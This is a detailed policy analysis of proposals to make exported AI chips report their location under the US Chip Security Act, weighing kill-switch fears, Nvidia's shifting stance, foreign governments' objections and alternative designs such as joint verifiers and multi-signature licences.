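What an attacker could do by taking over a chip monitor depends on the powers the monitor has:

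| Power | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|
| Receive signed reports | Read the fleet's data, hide tampered chips or accuse honest operators |
| Send nonces | Try to exploit a flaw in the code that handles them |
| Issue software updates | Run harmful code on every machine that installs them |
| Issue expiring licences | Stop chips by withholding renewals |
| Send stop commands | Stop chips at once |

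The Chip Security Act would require only reporting, or an alternative such as inspections. The Center for AI Safety quotes a clause under which the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch". The clause limits what the Act requires, but it would not stop a company from adding a kill switch or Congress from requiring one later, so the center's description of it as an explicit ban is too strong.

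Critics have some reason to expect Congress to go beyond location checks. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the 2025 bill would start with those checks. The Commerce and Defense departments would then study further mechanisms, including ways to slow chips down, and the government could require them within two years. Foster already plans a separate licensing bill.

A reporting system would make it easier to add a disabling function later, because it would give the monitor a list of chips, a way to identify each one and usually a network connection. The chips would still need firmware that can stop them. Nvidia signs its GPUs' firmware, so it could already write an update that adds this function, but operators could refuse to install it.

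Reporting rules could take away an operator's choice to refuse a firmware update. A monitor should reject firmware with known flaws, which in practice forces operators to install newer versions. If the next version also contained a licence check, an operator would have to accept it or fail attestation. This is probably the strongest link between requiring chips to report and being able to disable them. Independent experts could weaken that link by reviewing each version before it became compulsory, and a law could forbid the monitor from requiring any version that can disable a chip.

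Blocking the reporting channel would not rule out a kill switch. Expiring licences can be delivered on a memory stick, so by refusing to renew them, a government could disable chips that had never sent a report over a network.

### New and untested technology

In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms." Nvidia belongs to the association. According to Transformer, the association and other industry groups had asked in a July 2025 letter for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation.

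The Center for AI Safety calls the industry groups' position a catch-22, because they want proof that location checks work at global scale but oppose the deployment that could provide it. The Center also quotes Nvidia as having said that software for checking location was "technically feasible to develop".

Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he recalled Nvidia's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." He said the company never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster helped write the bill's case for tracking, so he is not a neutral witness.

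His account does fit other evidence. Nvidia had privately demonstrated location software by December 2025, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products.

Some companies support the bill. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reported in June on a letter from companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology and would profit if the law created demand for their services. In *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, ASF and GeoComply expect location checks to be the main way of complying, and GeoComply sells them. Support from companies that could profit is weak evidence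 that the checks would catch a determined smuggler.

Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 GPUs, so the claim that nobody has tried reporting at scale is now out of date. That is enough to show that routine reporting works on large fleets, but it is still small compared with the scale of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

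The industry groups are right that nobody has shown how well the checks resist cheating. Nobody has published error figures for signed location checks on a large fleet, and a stolen key would defeat the checks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Act, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than protections in the hardware. It argues that they would still deter large-scale smugglers, who would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. That argument holds unless a shared software flaw exposes every key at once.

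No single method is likely to suit every site. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighbouring systems confirm that they are still together. This would reveal the theft of one server, but a smuggler could defeat it by moving the whole group. Such a move is realistic, since Transformer reports that some smuggled shipments contain as many as 10,000 GPUs.

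The objection also assumes that every site would need an on-chip mechanism. Neuffer made his statement on March 3, and the text the House committee passed later that month allows on-site audits. The Center for AI Safety cites this option, along with certification by some US-headquartered companies, as an answer for air-gapped data centers.

Timing is another concern. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, according to Transformer, but IAPS estimated that location checks could be ready in as little as six months because they would need only a firmware update. A one-year deadline looks reasonable for location checks but far too short for new tamper sensors. The government could use the year to give a few hundred GPUs to a team of attackers and have them try to fake the chips' location, which would be much more useful than another year of argument about feasibility.

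### Cost and slower exports

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that security mechanisms could need extra components and power, and that even a small slowdown would matter across a large fleet. This is a fair objection to sealed enclosures or constant encryption, but it hardly applies to a few signed messages an hour. The exception is location software that requires a GPU to stay in confidential mode, which slows the GPU a little.

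IAPS first estimated that a software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Its later figure of up to $12.5 million a year allows for as many as 500 dedicated landmark servers at $25,000 each. Transformer notes that existing cloud servers might do the job for less, as they did in the H100 demonstration.

Even the highest estimate is small compared with the price of the chips. The Center for AI Safety values an estimated 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. If one fleet of 100,000 had to pay for all the landmarks, the annual cost per chip would be:

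$12,500,000 / 100,000 = $125

That is about 0.3 percent of the chip's price, and the cost would fall to $12.50 if a million chips shared the landmarks. These figures exclude the cost of staff to install the agents and investigate false alarms, which nobody seems to have estimated in print. Bot Mutiny reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology nevertheless found pings the most cost-effective of the options it studied.

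Licensing delays may cost exporters more than the technology does. The Commerce Department's new rules require export licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks were "now having to go through an entirely new layer of compliance". He was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it would help his customers get approved.

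Location reports could shorten licensing delays if officials accepted them as a reason to approve sales faster, but so far that is only a hope. If the government adds reporting without changing the licensing process, exporters will have two burdens, and the industry's complaint will be justified.

### Customers who might buy elsewhere

Neuffer warned that rushed security features could undermine global trust in American chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects some countries to turn to Chinese suppliers. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* makes a similar argument and favors giving the Bureau of Industry and Security more money and staff instead. Congress could both fund more inspectors and require chip reports, since more inspectors would help either way.

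The Center for AI Safety replies that the alternatives to verification are worse for exporters. If the United States can't tell where its chips go, it can either restrict sales to whole regions, which encourages countries there to invest in Chinese technology, or sell freely and accept more smuggling. Verification could let the United States sell more to trusted buyers.

Few customers could switch to Chinese chips now. According to Transformer, Huawei and other Chinese competitors were still far behind American companies in quality and scale in 2025. That may change, because Chinese companies were reportedly trying to triple their output of AI chips within a year.

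No one has yet measured how much a reporting requirement would reduce sales. Rudometkin's willingness to use Fleet Intelligence is some evidence that buyers would not leave in large numbers, but he is one reseller in a market with few alternatives. Nvidia's new rule for foreign neoclouds will be a better test, because researchers could compare Nvidia's sales to those companies with its sales to foreign buyers outside the rule, though the new export licences would complicate the comparison.

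Customers are probably more willing to accept monitoring if the monitor cannot stop the chips. A bank in Singapore might tolerate a weekly location check but refuse to build its services on chips that the US government could switch off. The competitiveness objection is therefore much stronger against licences that can disable chips than against reports.

### How Nvidia's position changed

Nvidia did not rule out reporting in its August 2025 statement, writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The Center for AI Safety quotes this line in defence of the Act but leaves out the word "optional", which matters because a legal requirement would not be optional. By the end of 2026, for some customers, Nvidia itself had dropped the condition that such features be optional.

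| Date | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|
| 2025, before the August statement | Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" |
| August 2025 | Rejects kill switches and backdoors, but supports optional monitoring software |
| December 2025 | Announces Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool |
| October 2026 | Calls diversion "insignificant" and declines to answer directly whether the tool could prevent smuggling |
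| Early November 2026 | Reportedly requires Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol if they want official partner status |
| November 30, 2026 | Announces that all neoclouds outside the United States must use the tool |
| December 3, 2026 | Huang tells senators that smuggling is happening |

Huang told a Senate hearing that, to his regret, he believed people were smuggling computers that contain Nvidia's chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). His written testimony for the hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), describes Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

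Political pressure probably explains much of the change. US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had bought Nvidia chips, over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says press reports about its business lack verifiable evidence. House lawmakers had questioned Huang for more than 11 hours two days before the Senate hearing.

Nvidia has not withdrawn its objection to kill switches, and Huang's written testimony does not mention the Chip Security Act. But the company can no longer easily argue that compulsory reporting is unworkable or unacceptable to customers, because it now requires reporting as a condition of doing business.

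## Foreign governments' objections, and designs meant to answer them

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit US export limits, but the US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then lifted the block about two weeks before the summons. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator was concerned that H20s could be tracked and turned off remotely. It demanded that Nvidia explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), submit "proof materials".

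Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* reports that the regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and adds that a summons is not usually a penalty. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

### What the regulator had to go on

The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World, gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It described no test of an H20 and no particular flaw. A day later, Chinese experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) were still discussing what would happen to Nvidia "if" somebody validated the risks. No technical evidence appears to have come out since.

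Nvidia announced its location software that December, which makes the claim about tracking look slightly more plausible in hindsight. But customers install that software on their own servers, and it doesn't show that an H20 has a hidden tracker or a remote off-switch.

Nvidia had no good way to prove its denial. Its firmware is closed, so outsiders can't check what it does, and even with a full copy of the code they couldn't rule out an extra circuit in the silicon.

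### Sales after the summons

Within two weeks, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work. This emphasis fits a real fear of espionage, but steering buyers away from Nvidia also helps Chinese chip makers, so the notices are weak evidence of what officials believed about the chip.

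The US government later allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200. Chinese demand seems to have been mixed. *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, covers reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought several H200s despite US export controls. Earlier, in March 2026, the newspaper cited an analyst who thought Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional" for China.

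### Beijing's reaction to the 2026 measures

In July 2026, reports emerged that the Senate would add three bills to the annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest and told the United States to stop "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In the quoted remarks, Liu does not mention location checks or backdoors.

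Beijing reacted more sharply to the Commerce Department's rule of November 16, 2026. Besides requiring the export licences for five countries described earlier, the rule will require data centers anywhere in the world to have a US licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China (CNA, *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson called this "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's sovereignty and security (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), but it also asked for talks (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

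On December 3, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about Jensen Huang's appearance in Congress. The ministry's spokesperson did not know the details but said China's position on US chip controls was unchanged, according to Sina's *外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的* (2026).

In 2025, China objected to what a chip might secretly do, but its public statements in 2026 were mostly about American power over trade, which better firmware can't fix.

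### What other buyers have said

Malaysia has the clearest position, and it does not oppose monitoring. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government is considering its own law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips. It wants anyone planning a data center to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs.

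After the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centers should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify all 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements.

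Malaysia complains that it has too little information. On December 1, Johari asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips and questioned how Malaysia could enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", as quoted in The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could soon make this problem worse by giving an American company a current inventory of chips in Malaysia that the Malaysian government lacks. Also on December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would not accept conditions that stop China from investing in Malaysia.

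The European Union wants to depend less on foreign technology in general. *EU reveals new plans to cut reliance on US and Chinese tech* (Hale, 2026) describes an updated Chips Act and new programmes for this purpose, and *EU's push for cloud sovereignty draws fragmentation warnings* (Chang, 2026) reports a similar drive in cloud services. After a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive in November, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the EU should work only with very trusted partners on AI, according to Money.pl's *Bruksela reaguje na skandal wokół szefa Nvidii* (2026). These reports suggest that the EU would want a share in running any monitor, although none of them gives an EU position on chips that report remotely.

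The positions of India, the Gulf states, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia on such reports are unclear. Dataquest, an Indian magazine, published an article against the Chip Security Act, but the writer works for the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents American technology companies. He writes that allies increasingly worry about the security and privacy of US technology, though he considers this unfounded. He also objects that a version of the Act discussed before the March committee vote raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". He predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their own chips as "tracking-free".

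### Four reasons to object

**Intelligence.** An inventory alone reveals a lot about what a country can do with AI. Suppose a foreign agency learns that a state laboratory has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumes that they run at 40 percent of full speed. It can then estimate how long the laboratory would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations:

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

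Hourly power readings would show when such a run started. Location matters more for a few hundred chips in a defence ministry than for a large commercial site, because a satellite can photograph a building that uses 120 megawatts.

**Dependence on a foreign licence issuer.** If chips need regular licences from an issuer in Washington, the issuer's bankruptcy, a lost signing key or a badly handled outage could stop computers in Jakarta, even if nobody intends harm. A scheme that only collects reports creates a milder dependence, but the monitor still decides which firmware is acceptable.

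**Coercion.** A government could also deliberately withhold licences during a dispute over something else, such as tariffs. The United States can already refuse to sell a country more chips. Reports add little to that threat, but licences extend it to chips the country has already bought and installed. Coercion is the strongest of the four objections.

**Unequal treatment.** Nvidia's new reporting rule covers neoclouds outside the United States, and the Chip Security Act covers exported chips. American companies can use the same chips at home without either obligation. In June, China's commerce ministry had already told Washington to stop "discriminatory measures," according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

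| Objection | Reports to one foreign state | Reports to a joint monitor | Licences from one foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Strong | Weaker, but every partner may learn something | Strong if requests include readings |
| Dependence | Mild | Mild | Strong |
| Coercion | Mild | Mild | Strong |
| Unequal treatment | Strong | Disappears only if every partner's chips report | Strong |

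Of the four objections, only the one about intelligence would apply to almost any remote report. The others depend mainly on who runs the scheme, whose chips it covers and whether it can disable them.

### Firmware that buyers can inspect

Petrie and colleagues address the fear of hidden functions by proposing to make the whole FlexHEG design open source, including the secure processor that monitors each accelerator's traffic. The owner could compile each firmware update from published code, and the chip would send nothing to a regulator unless the owner had reviewed and approved it.

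Checking the hardware is harder than inspecting the code. Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem with using protected processors in AI governance, because a buyer also has to know that the silicon matches the published design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If 1 percent of the chips had an extra circuit, a sample of 300 would probably include one of them. But at roughly $40,000 a chip, the test would destroy about $12 million worth of hardware. The buyer should choose the sample after delivery, so that a hostile supplier can't keep altered chips out of it. The imaging also has to be good enough to reveal the extra circuit.

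Open firmware weakens detection only a little. Attackers can study the code for flaws, but so can everyone else, and the attestation key stays secret. Letting owners review reports before they are sent weakens detection more, because an owner who can hold a report back can hide a failed one.

Petrie and colleagues described a project to build a basic prototype from ordinary parts, with open hardware and software, for under $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements, and in 2024 they expected the full design to take several years. Commercial products offer a partial precedent. Gloria Z describes private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the company Tinfoil in which the user's device checks what software the server is running before sending it any data. These services are in production, but none monitors chips for a government.

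### Reports limited to pass or fail

A chip can apply a rule itself and report only the result, which answers much of the intelligence objection. The monitor would learn that a chip was in a permitted region and below its usage limit, but not its coordinates or hourly total. It would still learn how many chips were reporting. A site could hide the number by sending one result for the whole building, but then the monitor wouldn't know which chip had failed or gone missing.

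The loss in detection depends on how the chip combines its tests. In the earlier example with impedance and electricity tests, about 1,100 honest chips in a fleet of 100,000 failed at least one test, but only one failed both. If each chip sent a single "fail" whenever either test failed, the monitor would get about 1,100 false alarms and couldn't narrow them down. Sending the two results separately would let the monitor pick out the chips that failed both, while revealing almost nothing more about the operator's work.

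A monitor that has only "pass" results also can't search past readings for signs of tampering that researchers discover later, such as a certain voltage pattern. A compromise is to keep the detailed readings in a sealed store at the site and let an inspector open only the part that concerns a suspicious chip.

A suspicious government may worry about data hidden in the signature itself. One common type of 64-byte signature depends on a secret random number, and firmware could replace this number with up to 32 bytes of stolen data. Anyone with a copy of the chip's signing key could recover it. With one report a day, 100,000 chips could leak:

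100,000 × 32 bytes = 3.2 MB a day

At that rate, copying a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take more than 850 years, but a single day would be enough to leak many passwords and documents. Reporting less often reduces this risk. So does a signature method that doesn't let the chip choose the random number, provided that somebody can check that the chip uses that method.

Attestation services already return pass-or-fail results for firmware. Researchers have proposed a pass-or-fail location check that runs on the chip, but nobody appears to have deployed one for AI chips.

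### A verification service under local or joint control

Malaysia could run its own verifier, collect reports from data centers in the country, and tell the US government only about failures. That would keep most of the data in Malaysia and give its authorities the records they lack. Nvidia's Trust Outpost, which is commercially available, provides part of the technology by letting a site store the data it needs to check its own GPUs.

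Washington would then have to trust the local government's judgement, and it recently differed with Malaysia's. On November 12, Johari said that he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of the cloud company Megaspeed, over claims that it had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He told reporters that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the GPUs for its own data centers. By the end of the month, the United States had blacklisted Speedmatrix, and Malaysia had told its data centers not to do business with it. Megaspeed says that it complies with US law. A purely local monitor could miss a diversion because the host country doesn't consider it one.

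Joint control avoids this problem by giving both governments the same evidence. Each sends its own nonce, and the chip signs a hash of the two:

nonce = H(nonce_A ‖ nonce_B)

Here nonce_A and nonce_B are the two governments' numbers, which let each government confirm that the report is fresh without relying on the other's verdict. If full reports are too revealing, a protected server running software that both governments have inspected could check them and release only failures. The attacks of 2025 showed that the server's operator could steal its attestation key, so the server would need a sealed enclosure and guards from both governments.

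Local or joint verification still relies on certificates from the chip maker, so a government that believes Nvidia would certify a false chip at Washington's request gains little from running the verifier. The parts for a joint service exist, but no two governments appear to have built one for AI chips.

### Licences that need several signatures

Requiring several issuers to sign each licence makes it harder for one government to cut off another, but who the issuers are matters more than how many must sign. For example, if there were five issuers and each licence needed three signatures, Washington and two close allies might hold three of the five keys. They could then approve or block any licence by themselves, and Beijing would have gained nothing from the arrangement.

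If only two rival governments issue licenses, no signature threshold works. Requiring one signature lets each government license its own chips without limit, while requiring both lets either government shut down the other's chips. A US–China scheme would therefore need other countries that both governments trust to issue licenses, or some limit on the effect of refusing to sign.

Permanently allowing some uses, such as work on small clusters, would limit what a country could lose in a dispute. In the version that Petrie and colleagues describe, FlexHEG chips might have to install an update every three months to keep working, and would accept it only with enough authorised signatures. An owner who objected to the new rules could always return to a basic version that permits only the permanently allowed uses. The country would lose its largest training runs but keep its hospitals' and banks'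 AI systems running.

This protection weakens the response to theft. A smuggler with 2,400 stolen chips could also switch to the basic version and rent the chips out in small groups. Collecting several signatures may delay urgent fixes for known security flaws. Multi-party signing is a mature technique, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also recommends it as protection against stolen licence keys. No AI chip on the market is known to require it.

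### Monitoring in both directions

Under a mutual scheme, American and Chinese chips would carry the same mechanism and report on the same terms. Of the designs discussed here, only this one fully answers the complaint about unequal treatment. Each government would also have a reason to ask for reports that reveal little, since it would have to supply the same information about its own laboratories.

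Petrie and colleagues intend FlexHEG for agreements of this kind. All parties would inspect the supply chain of the enclosures and secure processors, and the mechanism should be able to work in a data center with no outside connection. Because the chips would enforce the rules themselves, a treaty body would need fewer reports to confirm that everyone was complying.

The 2024 design could revive fears of a kill switch because an enclosure that detects tampering wipes the chip's secrets and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing many tiny fuses. At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, a fleet of 100,000 would lose ten working accelerators a month, worth about $400,000 in total. A foreign government would also want proof that nobody could trigger this mechanism remotely. Erasing only the attestation key would be less drastic and would still alert the monitor.

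Mutual monitoring covers only chips that have the mechanism. China is making its own accelerators and could leave the mechanism out of some, while the United States could keep older chips outside the scheme. Each side would need factory inspections or production records to find out how many unmonitored chips the other had. As of December 2026, Washington is pursuing export controls that cover other countries' chips, and there is no sign that it would let Beijing monitor US chips.

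### When a government blocks the reports

A state that still fears the reporting channel can order its data centers to close it. All 100,000 chips in a fleet might then stop checking in on the same day, and 2,400 missing ones would look the same as the rest. The missed check-ins would show that somebody had cut the connection, but not whether the aim was to prevent espionage or hide a diversion.

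Suppose the monitor thinks the odds are 1 to 20 that a government is hiding a large diversion. If such a government is twice as likely as an honest one to block reports, blocked reports raise the odds only to 1 to 10, which is enough to justify asking the government questions but hardly enough to accuse it.

Harsher penalties for missed check-ins, such as letting licences expire, would discourage a government from blocking reports. They would also confirm the fear of coercion that may have motivated the blocking.

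The monitor could learn more from a government's refusal to allow live check-ins if the two sides had agreed on an alternative. The government could let the chips store their signed reports and have its own security staff read every report before handing them over once a week. The monitor would lose live location checks and learn about problems later. If the government rejected both this arrangement and visits by inspectors from a neutral country, fear of a live connection to Washington would no longer explain the missing reports.
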